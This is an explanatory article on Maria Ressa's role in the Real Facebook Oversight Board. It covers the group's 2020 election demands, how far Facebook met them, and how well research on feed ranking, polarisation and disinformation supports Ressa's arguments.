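# Maria Ressa and the Real Facebook Oversight Board

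## Why critics set up a rival board, and why Ressa joined

On 25 September 2020, about 25 academics, civil rights leaders, politicians and journalists announced that they had formed the Real Facebook Oversight Board to criticise Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) in public before and after the US presidential election. They took the name from the Oversight Board, which Facebook was then setting up to rule on disputes over individual posts. The critics had no power over the company. One of the group's first members was Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-founded and leads the news site Rappler.

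Ressa spent almost two decades at CNN and then ran the news division of ABS-CBN, the largest Philippine broadcaster (Bloomberg Businessweek, *What Happens When the Government Uses Facebook as a Weapon?*, 2017). She shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize with the Russian editor Dmitry Muratov. Since 2016, when Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency, much of her work has concerned him and the killings in his campaign against drugs. In December 2026 she was the first prosecution witness at his trial for crimes against humanity at the International Criminal Court (Cole, *Nobel Peace Prize winner waves at Duterte as she testifies*, 2026). Duterte denies the charges. She testified largely about disinformation and the use of social media against Duterte's critics and the families of people killed in the drug war, according to Umil (*Ressa’s testimony proves a culture of impunity during Duterte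 presidency*, 2026). Disinformation on social media had also brought her into conflict with Facebook ten years earlier.

### The official board in September 2020

Facebook moderates content by deciding every day which posts to remove, label, show to fewer people or leave alone. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had come to argue that the company shouldn't make so many of the important decisions by itself. He first described an independent "Supreme Court" for them in April 2018, according to Solon's *While Facebook works to create an oversight board* (2020), an NBC News report. A post that November set out the proposal, and in January 2019 Facebook published a draft charter, which Newcomb covered in *Facebook is creating an independent board to help with tough calls* (2019).

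Facebook had a lot of influence over the Oversight Board's first appointments but much less control over members once they were appointed. It picked four co-chairs, worked with them to choose 16 more members, and announced all 20 in May 2020. Members contracted with the board itself, and Facebook could not remove them. The company funded the board through a $130 million trust that it could not revoke. In *Welcoming the Oversight Board*, Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, promised that the board alone would choose new members once it had 40.

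A user whose post Facebook had removed could appeal to the board after losing an appeal to Facebook. The board would select a small number of cases out of many thousands, favouring those that affected many users or raised questions about Facebook's policies. A rotating panel of members would consider each case, and the whole board would review the panel's decision before it became final, as the board explained in the Star Tribune. The process could take up to 90 days. Facebook had to carry out the ruling unless doing so would break the law. The board could also recommend policy changes, but Facebook promised only to respond to them publicly and in good faith.

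At first, users could appeal only against removals. The Oversight Board said that over the following months it would also let people appeal to have a post taken down, and that Facebook could refer cases of its own. Critics saw the initial limit as a serious gap because the posts that angered them most in 2020 were ones Facebook had left up. Solon's example was Donald Trump's "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", which some readers took as a call for violence against Americans. The board also had no say over how the company made its money. Rebecca MacKinnon, the founding director of Ranking Digital Rights, which grades technology companies on human rights, pointed out that the board could not stop exploitative collection of users' data (quoted in Ingram, *Experts weigh in on Facebook’s new Oversight Board*, 2020).

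The board's timing was another concern. Zuckerberg had said in June 2019 that the board should launch by the end of that year. *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020), by the progressive campaign group Accountable Tech, lists that promise in a timeline of missed dates. The group was already urging the board's members to demand more authority or step down, as Solon reported in *Months before it starts, Facebook's oversight board is already under fire* (2020). On 24 September 2020, Facebook said that the board would launch in October. A board spokesperson then told reporters to expect user appeals to open in mid or late October if software tests went to plan, according to Axios' *Facebook critics take on its Oversight Board*. An appeal received on 15 October might not have had an answer until 13 January, and nobody expected a ruling before the US election on 3 November.

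The delay was only part of the problem. If the board had opened on time, it could have decided some cases during 2020 and perhaps shaped the rules that Facebook applied that autumn. But it still would have been poorly suited to election week. Its procedure, with a panel, a full-board review and a 90-day limit, works for setting precedents but is too slow for a false claim about a polling place, which does its damage in hours.

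### The critics' group

The Real Facebook Oversight Board was a project of The Citizens, a UK advocacy group founded by Carole Cadwalladr, who wrote for the Guardian and the Observer. In March 2018 she had published the investigation that made Cambridge Analytica famous. The political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. "This is an emergency response," Solon quoted her as saying at the launch. She expected a series of incidents before and after the vote in which Facebook would be crucial, and wanted a panel of experts who could respond to the company's account of events in real time.

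The Citizens had set up a similar body earlier in the pandemic, when it crowdfunded an independent panel of scientists as an alternative to the British government's scientific advisory group, which critics accused of being secretive about its advice. Both times, The Citizens brought together respected outsiders as a counterpart to an official body and had them deliberate in public.

The Real Facebook Oversight Board planned to hold weekly public meetings about Facebook on Zoom, after a first session on Facebook Live on 1 October hosted by the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Its agenda went well beyond the removal of individual posts to include political advertising, networks of automated accounts, militias that organised through Facebook's events pages, the spread of the QAnon conspiracy theory through Facebook groups, and algorithmic amplification, which is the extra reach a post gains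 when the platform's ranking and recommendation software shows it to more people. The group soon also made three demands of Facebook about the election.

The group's conclusions would not bind Facebook. *Philippines' Maria Ressa among critics planning Facebook 'oversight board'*, an Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post, described the group as having no authority over the company and as "not an actual 'board'". Axios obtained what appeared to be the project's pitch deck, which promised "stunts, viral video, celebrity endorsement and skillful media management" and dismissed the official board as a whitewash. A Facebook spokesman replied that the members were mostly longtime critics with a new channel for old complaints. The deck suggests that the organisers were building a publicity campaign with expert members, and that they borrowed the official board's name to criticise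 it.

The members brought several kinds of expertise. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights organisation Color of Change, had helped lead an advertisers' boycott of Facebook that summer. Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor emerita, had coined the term surveillance capitalism for a business model that profits from collecting data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it. Toomas Hendrik Ilves was a former president of Estonia. Roger McNamee was an early investor in Facebook, and Yael Eisenstat had run election integrity operations for political advertising there. Election integrity here means protecting a vote and its count from false claims, intimidation and incitement on the platform.

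Ressa was a founding member of the group but did not start it. Rappler (2020), the news site she headed, counted her as one of 25 experts and credited The Citizens with developing the project. A later membership list on the group's own page, The Citizens' *The Real Facebook Oversight Board*, includes her and identifies Cadwalladr as the founder of The Citizens. Some Philippine coverage gave Ressa a larger role, perhaps because her name was on the launch list. Berdos (2021), for example, wrote in *Government officials, organizations congratulate Ressa for Nobel Peace Prize win* that she "co-founded" the group. But the launch reports don't indicate that she conceived the group, ran it or spoke for it.

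The Citizens and Rappler were also linked through their funders. Luminate, which funded the Citizens, was a spin-off of the philanthropic investment firm Omidyar Network, which had invested in Rappler. This link isn't evidence of how Ressa came to join.

### Ressa and Facebook, 2012 to 2020

Ressa worked with Facebook before she became a critic of it. According to the Taipei Times (2020), Rappler launched on Facebook in 2012 and later became a full news site with a monthly audience of 12 million. For its first interview, Ressa's team filmed a Facebook video in her apartment with a cosplay model who had nearly a million followers. Ressa told Nieman Lab that Rappler grew by 100 to 300 percent a year in its early years, partly because of Facebook. In 2015 Rappler became a featured site on Internet.org, Facebook's free internet service for poorer countries. In January 2016 Facebook co-sponsored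 a Rappler forum for presidential candidates, which only Duterte attended.

Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Facebook staff flew in the same month to train the presidential campaigns, including Duterte's, in how to use the platform. His campaign then organised hundreds of volunteers to pass on each day's messages through networks that mixed real and fake accounts. Ressa at first admired the campaign's use of social media, calling it "groundbreaking".

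Ressa changed her mind within months of the election. In September 2016 a bomb killed 14 people at a night market in Davao City, and Duterte declared a national state of emergency. That weekend the most-read story on Rappler was a six-month-old item about a man police had caught with an explosive device in the same city. Pages that had promoted Duterte's candidacy were circulating it, and commenters treated it as a justification for the emergency, though it had nothing to do with the bombing. Ressa based her article "Propaganda War: Weaponizing the Internet" on this episode and an earlier one.

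The attacks began within hours. Ressa later reported up to 90 hate messages an hour, including threats of rape, and her report set off another wave. She sent her social media team to counselling and put an armed guard in front of the office. The attacks did much less damage to Rappler's audience than to its staff. By November, Rappler had lost 52,000 Facebook followers, about 1 percent of the total, to a campaign urging people to unfollow it.

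Rappler's data team had spent months tracking the accounts that attacked Duterte's critics. Ressa picked out 26 particularly virulent ones. All of them were fake, followed one another and posted nearly the same content, which also appeared on imitation news sites. The team put them into a database it nicknamed the Shark Tank, which it began to fill automatically from public pages. By late 2017 the database held more than 12 million accounts that had created or spread pro-Duterte messages or false news, though Ressa wasn't sure how many of them were real people.

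She took the evidence to Facebook, first to its Asia-Pacific division. In April 2017 she and a group of other entrepreneurs met Zuckerberg at the company's annual developer conference in San Jose. She told him that Facebook was in effect the most important public space in the Philippines (97 percent of Filipinos online had an account), objected politely to its use for government propaganda, and invited him to come and see. A few days later she wrote to a Facebook manager in New York that nobody had dealt with the problems in her earlier emails, and attached some of the Shark Tank data. She wrote to two more managers in May. Facebook had just announced that it would suspend 30,000 fake accounts before the French election, and she wanted to know why the Philippines got workshops on online manners instead. In another email she suggested that the company change its algorithm to distinguish credible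 news from harassment and government propaganda.

Mia Garlick, Facebook's head of safety programmes for the region, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the company allowed open criticism of public figures but would remove threats and hate speech against journalists "when reported to us". This offer to deal with individual messages after a victim had flagged them did not address the coordinated networks Ressa was describing or her request for a change in what the software promoted.

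For a long time Ressa kept her criticism of Facebook mild, partly out of fear. The platform was still Rappler's main source of traffic, and she worried that a small change to its algorithm could crush the site. By November 2017 she was telling members of the US Congress that autocrats were using Facebook to manipulate the public. "Either they're negligent or they're complicit in state-sponsored hate," she said of the company that month.

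Rappler and Facebook stayed in contact after that, and Rappler became a partner in Facebook's third-party fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations rate posts for accuracy. When its staff rated a post false, they also traced the network that had spread it and reported repeat offenders to Facebook, as they had been doing since 2016. In February 2019, Ressa was giving a presentation to a group of Facebook executives when officers came to the newsroom to arrest her, according to the New Statesman (2022). Facebook did sometimes act. In September 2020, the month the critics' group launched, it took down Chinese influence operations that had targeted Ressa, by her account.

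Ressa was by then appealing against a prison sentence. On 15 June 2020, a Manila court had convicted her and a former Rappler researcher of cyberlibel over a 2012 article about a businessman and sentenced each to six months and one day to six years in prison, according to the press freedom organisation CPJ. The Supreme Court has still not ruled on their appeal, though in March 2026 the government's lawyers urged it to acquit both, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Rappler cleared as Supreme Court terminates landmark ownership dispute*.

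The launch coverage contains little about why Ressa joined the group. Rappler's report had no comment from her, and the Associated Press used a remark she had made in August. The best evidence is an interview with Tech Policy Press about seven months later, Hendrix's *Maria Ressa* (2021). She said she had been patient with Facebook from 2016 to 2018 because her years in CNN's distant bureaus had taught her how slowly news from Southeast Asia reaches a headquarters. But "we've been asking for systemic solutions", she said, and after five years she believed she understood exactly why none had come. She called this "part of the reason I joined the Real Facebook Oversight Board". In the same answer she said that she recognised the role Facebook played and hadn't "completely given up on them", and a little later she mentioned that she was still the company's partner.

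## What the group demanded, and what Facebook then did

The Real Facebook Oversight Board held its first public meeting by video on 30 September 2020, though Rappler had announced it for 1 October. The members made three demands of Facebook about the US presidential election on 3 November:

- Facebook should remove posts that incite violence, whoever wrote them, including elected officials.
- It should ban all paid advertising that mentioned the presidential result, from election night until one candidate was president-elect and the other had conceded.
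- Until then, it should also label ordinary posts about the result "untrue and premature".

Jonathan Greenblatt, chief executive of the Anti-Defamation League, argued that Facebook already had rules against incitement but didn't apply them. Computer Weekly's *Facebook critics launch ‘Real Facebook Oversight Board’* reports his example, a militia that had organised through Facebook in Kenosha, Wisconsin, that August. Kyle Rittenhouse, then 17, shot two people dead there during protests over a police shooting, and a jury later acquitted him. Users had flagged the militia's page several times, but Facebook took it down only after the killings. Members of the Real Facebook Oversight Board also pointed to a Trump campaign ad, still running at the time, in which Donald Trump Jr. called for an "army" of supporters to protect ballots.

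The advertising ban was meant to apply while votes were being counted. The group said the ban could prevent violence if the candidates contested the result, according to Good Morning America's *Critics call for Facebook to protect democracy with 3 urgent steps*. The labels were to cover the same period, because a false claim of victory can also spread through unpaid posts.

In hindsight, I think most readers would say that tying both to a concession was a mistake, because it let a losing candidate decide when the measures ended.

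News organisations called the election for Joe Biden on 7 November, but Donald Trump did not acknowledge the coming change of administration until 7 January 2021. Taken literally, the demand would have required Facebook to label accurate posts about Biden's victory "untrue" for two months.

Jessica González, co-chief executive of the media advocacy group Free Press, said the demands were narrow because members had learned that Facebook would otherwise claim it was already doing what they asked. Facebook did respond in roughly that way, pointing out that it had already promised labels and had banned ads that declared victory early. The arguments that Computer Weekly reported came from members other than Ressa.

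### The claim of a "first victory"

Within hours of the meeting, Rob Leathern, a director of product management at Facebook, announced that the company would reject ads that sought to delegitimise the election. "Day 1: Our first victory," the group tweeted, calling the rule one of its key demands. Vice ran the headline *An Outside Oversight Group Is Forcing Facebook to Get Its Shit Together*, though it said in the article that the timing might be a coincidence. Facebook did not immediately answer when Vice asked whether the demand had led to the rule.

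The sequence of events, in US dates, gives the group a weak case:

- 3 September: In Facebook's *New Steps to Protect the US Elections* (2020), the company promised to take no new political ads in the final week. It also promised to label posts that sought to delegitimise the outcome and candidates' premature claims of victory.
- 23 September: A Facebook spokesman said that the company would reject political ads claiming victory before the result was known, as The Washington Times (2020) reported.
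- 25 September: The critics' group announced itself. Google told advertisers the same day that it would pause election ads once the polls closed, according to Fortune (2020).
- 28 September: Biden's campaign manager accused Facebook of "regression" on voting disinformation in a letter to Zuckerberg, which Axios' *Biden campaign blasts Facebook for "regression"* (2020) made public.
- 29 September: Trump cast doubt on postal ballots in the first presidential debate.
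- 30 September: The group met, and Leathern announced the new advertising rule.
- 6 October: Facebook banned all pages, groups and Instagram accounts representing QAnon.
- 7 October: Facebook announced a pause on political ads after the polls closed and a ban on some calls for poll watching.

Leathern presented his rule as "further clarity on policies we recently announced", in tweets quoted in The Hill's *Facebook to reject ads that seek to delegitimize election, voting methods* (2020). CNN's *Facebook will reject ads that spread doubt on election results or methods* (2020) also described it as an update to the existing policy on premature victory ads. Advertising Law Updates' *Facebook Expands Restrictions on Election-Related Advertising* lists the claims the rule covered, including that voter fraud was widespread, that a lawful way of voting was corrupt, and that a result was fraudulent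 because counting ran past election day. Facebook is unlikely to have written such a detailed rule in the few hours after the meeting. The group's launch five days earlier might have hurried the announcement, but so might the Biden campaign's letter or the debate.

The rule also differed from the group's demand. The group wanted Facebook to keep out every ad about the presidential result during the count, including accurate ones. Facebook banned certain false or misleading claims, and the ban took effect immediately, before there was a result. An ad in early October that called postal voting fraudulent broke Facebook's rule but wasn't covered by the group's demand.

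The QAnon ban is even weaker evidence of the group's influence, because QAnon was on the group's agenda but not among its three demands, and Facebook had begun restricting the movement in August.

### How far Facebook met the demands

Facebook came closest to meeting the group's demands on advertising. When Google announced its pause, Facebook had no stated plan for ads after election night, according to the Albany Herald's *Google will temporarily stop running election ads after Election Day*. Twelve days later, Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, announced in *Preparing for Election Day* (2020) that the company would temporarily stop all US ads about social issues, elections and politics when the polls closed. This pause was broader than the one the group demanded, which covered only ads mentioning the presidential result, but it was also shorter. Facebook first expected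 it to last a week, then on 11 November told advertisers to expect another month, as Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Facebook extends temporary ban on all political ads*. The pause ended in mid-December, according to Duke Science & Society, while Trump was still refusing to concede.

Facebook largely met this demand, but its measure looked more like Google's than the group's. Both companies' pauses of political ads began when the polls closed and were initially due to last about a week. Axios' *Facebook says it will block political ads after polls close* (2020) noted that Google had told advertisers of its rule two weeks earlier.

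On a press call, reporters asked Facebook what had changed. In the transcript published by Facebook (2020), Mike Isaac of the New York Times recalled that the company had described its previous set of changes as the last. Rosen answered that the company had continued planning for different scenarios and that new measures seemed appropriate for the final stretch. He and his colleagues also credited civil rights experts. Nobody on the call mentioned the Real Facebook Oversight Board, but several of its members led civil rights organisations. One of them, Derrick Johnson of the NAACP, said his organisation had held many conversations with Facebook. These members may have influenced the company through their own organisations, before the group existed or alongside it.

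Facebook only partly met the demand on labels. If a presidential candidate claimed victory early, it would label the post with a note that counting was still in progress. Anyone's posts questioning the legitimacy of the election would get a label with reliable information about voting. But Facebook did not agree to label every post about the result, and it did not adopt the words "untrue and premature". It had announced the main elements on 3 September, so the group can't have caused them.

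The incitement demand is harder to judge because it was about enforcement. Facebook's election policies, as the company summarised them, already prohibited any advocacy of violence over voting or the outcome, and it had long claimed to apply such rules to politicians. On 7 October it tightened one rule by banning calls to watch the polls that used militarised language or suggested that the aim was to intimidate people. Monika Bickert, who ran content policy, gave "army" and "battle" as examples of such language.

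The new rule directly addressed the kind of speech in the Trump Jr. video, which Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, had earlier treated as metaphorical, according to a reporter on the call. Facebook didn't apply the rule to old posts. Bickert said the company would remove the video if somebody posted it again, so the existing copy could stay up. A Facebook executive said work on the rule had gone on for many months. The group had shown reporters the video a week before, but civil rights groups had also been complaining about such language, and the sources don't show how much each influenced the rule.

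By late October the group wanted Facebook to delete posts that claimed victory prematurely, after asking a month earlier for them to be labeled. In *Facebook’s fight against outside oversight*, Abril (2020) also described the group's live commentary on Zuckerberg's Senate testimony and its event with one current and two former Facebook moderators. Cadwalladr told Abril that one of the group's main goals was to be "a complete pain in the ass to Facebook".

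### Labels during the count

Trump claimed victory while states were still counting millions of votes, and Facebook labelled his posts, as it had planned. Elemia reported for Rappler in *Real Facebook Oversight Board slams Facebook for ‘amplifying’ Trump poll fraud claims* that the group called the labels "grossly inadequate" because users could still like and share the posts. One post about "surprise ballot dumps" had nearly 60,000 shares, 161,000 comments and 575,000 reactions. Another, which alleged that groups were "stealing the election", had 24,000 shares. The group also complained of a "tiny label" on a Trump campaign post claiming victory in Pennsylvania.

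These figures show that false claims reached a large audience despite the labels. They don't show how far the posts would have spread without the labels, and some of the comments and reactions may have come from people who disagreed. The group also accused Facebook of "actively amplifying" the claims. It would have needed evidence of how Facebook's ranking software treated the posts to support that accusation, and share counts can't provide it.

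The Real Facebook Oversight Board later cited research by Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, in its *Facebook Quarterly Harms Report Q2 2021*. Trump's labelled posts had earned about 2.6 times as many interactions on average as his posts overall, according to a reader's notes on the report. This seemed to help the group's case, but Facebook labelled posts about voting and the election, which probably would have drawn more attention than his other posts anyway.

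The group also found a gap in the advertising pause. News publishers were exempt from Facebook's disclosure rules for political ads, and the group said partisan outlets were exploiting the exemption.

### The Quarterly Harms Reports

After the election, the group began publishing Quarterly Harms Reports about Facebook's effects. It released the July 2021 report on the day of Facebook's earnings call and laid out body bags marked "disinfo kills" at the company's Washington office. The report's main finding was that five "known disinformation superspreaders" had held the top spot on Facebook 83.4 percent of the time in the second quarter.

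The data came from a Twitter account run by Kevin Roose of the New York Times. Each day it used CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Facebook owned, to list the ten best-performing US posts containing links. Both Input and *Photos show body bags that read 'disinfo kills'* (Haasch, 2021) traced the figure to this account. The group counted how often the first post on each daily list came from one of five sources, which Mother Jones' *A New Report Shows How Trump Keeps Buying Facebook Ads* (2021) named as Sean Hannity, Ben Shapiro, Dan Bongino, Franklin Graham and Fox News. The result is roughly 76 of the quarter's 91 days.

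This is decent evidence that a few conservative pages dominated one ranking, but much weaker evidence about disinformation, because the group classified sources rather than individual posts. A true story or a prayer from one of the five sources counted the same as a false claim about vaccines. The ranking also left out posts without links and everything below first place.

CrowdTangle measured interactions such as shares and comments, while Facebook preferred to count views. A post can provoke many interactions without being among the most widely seen, so a ranking by one measure cannot refute a ranking by the other. In August 2021 Facebook published its first report on the most-viewed domains, links, pages and posts in the US, alongside its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021).

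The group drew a stronger conclusion than its figure could support. It argued that disabling engagement for the five sources would significantly reduce COVID disinformation, according to The Hill's *Activists protest Facebook’s ‘failure’ on disinformation with body bags outside DC office*. Supporting that claim would require knowing how much COVID disinformation came from those sources. The report's figure for anti-vaccine content was about different people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had attributed most of the anti-vaccine content it studied to a "Disinformation Dozen" that included Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Facebook disputed that finding but removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to the twelve, according to First Draft's *Facebook removed 20 million posts for Covid-19 misinformation. Is it enough?*

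The Real Facebook Oversight Board worked with the campaign group Stop Funding Heat on the October 2021 report, which came out before the COP26 climate summit. The report put daily views of climate misinformation on Facebook at 1.3 million. The Citizens' summary gives this number without a method, a list of the pages studied or a margin of error. Outsiders generally couldn't see how many views other people's posts received, so the figure is presumably an estimate from other data.

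Even if the figure is right, 1.3 million views a day is small for a platform with about 1.9 billion daily users, at less than one view for every thousand users. The true total could be much higher if the researchers counted only a selection of pages. Either way, the number alone doesn't justify The Citizens' description of climate misinformation as "rampant".

The reports are also poor evidence of Ressa's own views. The Citizens' *Latest Quarterly Harms Report shows Meta’s big quarter platforming pedophiles* (2023) includes a notice from the group that its statements do not reflect every member's position.

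### The demands for the 2022 elections

The group's later demands went beyond the US and beyond individual posts. It asked Meta to change its algorithm to favour credible news and push down hate and disinformation, to invest equally and adequately in moderating languages other than English, and to restore academic researchers' access so they could monitor elections in 2022, when the Philippines and Brazil both elected presidents. This focus on the platform's design was closer to what Ressa had been asking for since 2017.

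The group's demand for changes to the algorithm had a precedent. Facebook had briefly given reputable news sources more weight after the 2020 vote, and the July 2021 report claimed that most top posts then came from CNN, NPR or the New York Times. The reader's notes on that report date the change to 7–10 November. The change shows that Facebook could adjust its ranking quickly when it wanted to. Its effect is less clear, because news organisations called the election on 7 November and people would have shared a lot of mainstream news that weekend anyway. Facebook reversed the change, and the group was still asking for something like it in 2023.

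Facebook's own research supported the demand on languages. The company had translated only a few of its categories for reporting hate speech into Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages, according to an internal note from January 2021 cited in CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. Facebook answered this kind of criticism by citing the $13 billion it had spent on safety since 2016, but that total doesn't show how much went to any language. The group didn't define "equal", which could have meant equal spending per user, per post or per language. These would lead to very different budgets, so González's 2020 advice about being specific would have helped here.

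Researchers' access had become a dispute in August 2021, when Facebook disabled accounts tied to a New York University project on political advertising, according to MediaWell's news digest. Laura Edelson, who worked on the project, was a member of the group. A notice that Facebook (2021) first posted in February 2021 and later updated says that in May 2022 the company gave researchers in a pilot programme more data on how advertisers targeted political ads, and that it opened applications to other researchers that September. This met only part of the group's demand, because the data covered advertising and the group had asked to monitor content in general.

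Facebook had meanwhile broken up the team that ran CrowdTangle, the tool behind the group's best-known statistic. A regular user told the Columbia Journalism Review that she expected the company to close it "any day now". Meta shut it down in August 2024.

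## What Ressa argued about moderation and algorithms

Ressa gave her views on Facebook in interviews, testimony and speeches while she belonged to the Real Facebook Oversight Board, not in the group's statements. In October 2021, when the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen went public as the source of a large leak of internal documents, Jessica González wrote the group's response. Rappler interviewed González about it and mentioned Ressa only as a fellow member.

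González said in that response that "Facebook is beyond hope". Ressa had been less harsh six months earlier. She told Hendrix that the platforms couldn't be part of a solution while they were in denial, but were too big to leave out of one. She added that "if they fail, we wind up failing as well".

### Downstream and upstream

Ressa summarized her argument for Canadian parliamentarians in spring 2022, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. She compared the problems to points along a river, with content moderation "the furthest downstream". She said the platforms wanted everyone to debate moderation because they kept making money as long as the debate stayed there.

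Ressa argued that algorithmic amplification, which she called "opinions embedded in code", comes before moderation. The phrase is from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Programmers have to decide what a ranking system should reward, such as comments, shares or time spent, and their decision affects how far each post spreads before a moderator sees it.

Ressa identified surveillance capitalism as the source of the problem. A company with this business model needs people's attention and data, so it has a reason to rank posts by how much reaction they provoke. She wrote in her 2022 book *How to Stand Up to a Dictator* that "spreading anger and hatred is better for Facebook's business", a passage quoted in Montecito Journal's *Standing up to Dictators… and Facebook… to Save Democracy*. She told the Canadians that safety, privacy, antitrust and moderation looked like separate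 problems but all stemmed from this business model.

In an interview after she won the Nobel Prize, carried in VOA's *Philippine Nobel Winner Ressa Calls Facebook 'Biased Against Facts'* (2021), Ressa made her best-known charge against Facebook, that the world's largest distributor of news was "biased against facts" and "biased against journalism". A Facebook spokesperson replied that the company continued to invest heavily in removing harmful content and making it less visible, and that it believed in press freedom. The spokesperson mostly addressed moderation, leaving open whether the ranking software gave false posts an advantage.

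Ressa also told The Markup that Facebook "doesn't distinguish between fact and fiction". This fits with her other complaint if false posts provoke more reactions than true ones, because software that ranks posts by reactions will then favour falsehoods even if nobody designed it to.

The business model can't be the whole explanation, because Facebook was already selling targeted advertising in 2012, when Ressa believed it enabled democracy. "We drank the Kool Aid," she said of that period at a fact-checking conference, and she attributed the change since then to a shift in the business model (Poynter, 2024). To support her argument, she would have to identify something that changed after 2012, and specific design decisions are better candidates.

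### Friends of friends, personal feeds and the 2018 news cut

Ressa mainly blames two such decisions. One is recommending friends of friends, which platforms do to enlarge people's networks and keep them on the site. She told Hendrix that Philippine news organisations agreed on the facts in 2016 and that the country had no divide like the one between CNN and Fox. Then Duterte won the presidency with an "us against them" style. His supporters and opponents each added friends of friends, who tended to agree with them, and by her account the two camps moved further apart every year.

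Ressa also objects to personalisation, which gives each user a different selection of posts based on past behaviour. She thinks it feeds people's existing biases and leaves them without shared facts to argue about. Rappler doesn't use it. In a late 2021 interview, WNYC Studios' *The Nobel Prize Winner Maria Ressa on the Turmoil at Facebook*, she asked how a democracy could survive "almost 3 billion Truman shows". She said in the same interview that Facebook had worked well when users had a campus ID and the feed was chronological.

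She also points to Facebook's decision in January 2018 to favour posts from family and friends over posts from publishers. She told Hendrix that some news organisations lost as much as 60 percent of their traffic, although Rappler lost less. In her view, the change muted the facts but not disinformation, because disinformation travelled "through family and friends".

The weak step in this argument is the one from lost traffic to more disinformation. Zuckerberg expected news to fall only from about 5 percent of the feed to about 4 percent. Some publishers clearly lost much more than that, but their losses don't show what replaced their posts in Filipino users' feeds. Facebook's own staff supplied better evidence. Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, that company researchers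 had found misinformation and violent content to be unusually common among reshared posts, which the 2018 change promoted. This finding supports Ressa's view of the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size in the Philippines.

### Why she wants rules on design

When an interviewer at WNYC worried about governments deciding what is fact and what is hate speech, Ressa agreed that they shouldn't. "It's not about content and that's where you run into the free speech issues," she said. She wanted legislators to require "radical transparency" about what goes into the algorithms, and to apply existing laws, such as those on fraud, to conduct online. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Disinformation on Steroids* reports that she also urged a European audience to regulate the technology and leave content alone.

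The argument is strongest on fake accounts, because a company can remove an account whose owner is pretending to be someone else without judging its posts. In March 2019, Facebook took down a Philippine network for "coordinated inauthentic behavior" and linked it to a businessman who had said he helped manage Duterte's 2016 social media campaign, according to VOA. Limits on friend recommendations or delays on resharing would also work without judging content. So does a rule in the EU's Digital Services Act that requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user.

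Ressa's argument is weaker on ranking for truth. Somebody has to decide which sources are credible before software can promote them, which brings back the free-speech problem. American law adds another difficulty. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as constitutionally protected expression, though it left open whether this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Ressa's appeal to Congress to reform or revoke Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most liability for users' posts, also fits badly with her argument, because platforms facing lawsuits over posts would probably moderate more. She defended the appeal to the Canadians as immediate help for people on the front lines, since the European laws would take time.

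The group's September 2020 demands were mostly downstream by this measure, as they concerned incitement, advertisements and labels. The organisers had wider interests, and in *How fake real oversight board is* (2020) a spokesperson complained that the press had misreported the project as being about content moderation. But an election was five weeks away, and Facebook could change a rule on ads faster than it could redesign its feed.

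Ressa had already said in August 2020 that platforms had built a system in which "lies laced with anger and hate spread faster than facts", as the South China Morning Post noted when the group launched. The group later demanded changes to the algorithm that would result in more credible news and less hate, whereas Ressa in 2021 asked first for the public to be able to see how the ranking worked.

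### How well the evidence supports her

By Hendrix's account, Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that there was scant evidence that social media drives polarisation, and denied that Facebook's business was about keeping people online. Another executive pointed to studies in which polarisation was rising before social media existed. In reply, Ressa relied largely on her experience ("I see its impact. I live it"), along with Zuboff's work and *The Hype Machine* by the MIT researcher Sinan Aral. She also warned that platforms funded much of the research.

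Aral had co-written the best-known study of whether lies travel faster than the truth, *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). He, Vosoughi and Roy followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and found that users were 70 percent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. Automated accounts spread both at about the same rate, so the difference came from human choices. Twitter also showed posts in chronological order for most of that period. The study supports Ressa's claim that lies travel faster but gives little reason to blame ranking for their spread.

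There is better evidence that ranking promotes anger. Facebook once counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. Its data scientists found in 2019 that posts attracting that reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, according to Merrill and Oremus in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), a Washington Post report. Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero in September 2020, and users then saw less misinformation without becoming less active. These findings count against Zuckerberg's denial, but also against the idea that Facebook's profits depended on the anger.

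Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the posts that the ranking software showed to about 800 users with the posts a chronological feed would have shown them. Among political posts, 62 percent of those the software picked expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of those in the chronological feed.

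Whether any of this changes people's politics is a separate matter, and the largest experiments found no sign of it. Academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting US users for three months around the 2020 election:

- **Chronological feeds:** Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched some of their more than 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram participants to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by about two-thirds. Polarisation did not measurably change.
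- **No reshares:** In a companion experiment, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People saw less political news, including from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news. Their opinions stayed the same.
- **Fewer like-minded sources:** Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of about 23,000 users. None of eight measures of attitudes moved detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

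The last of these is the most direct test of Ressa's argument about personalisation, and its result contradicted her. The chronological experiment also counts against her preference for the old feed, since returning to it exposed people to more unreliable material. But the fall in time spent shows that ranking keeps people on the site, which she says is its purpose.

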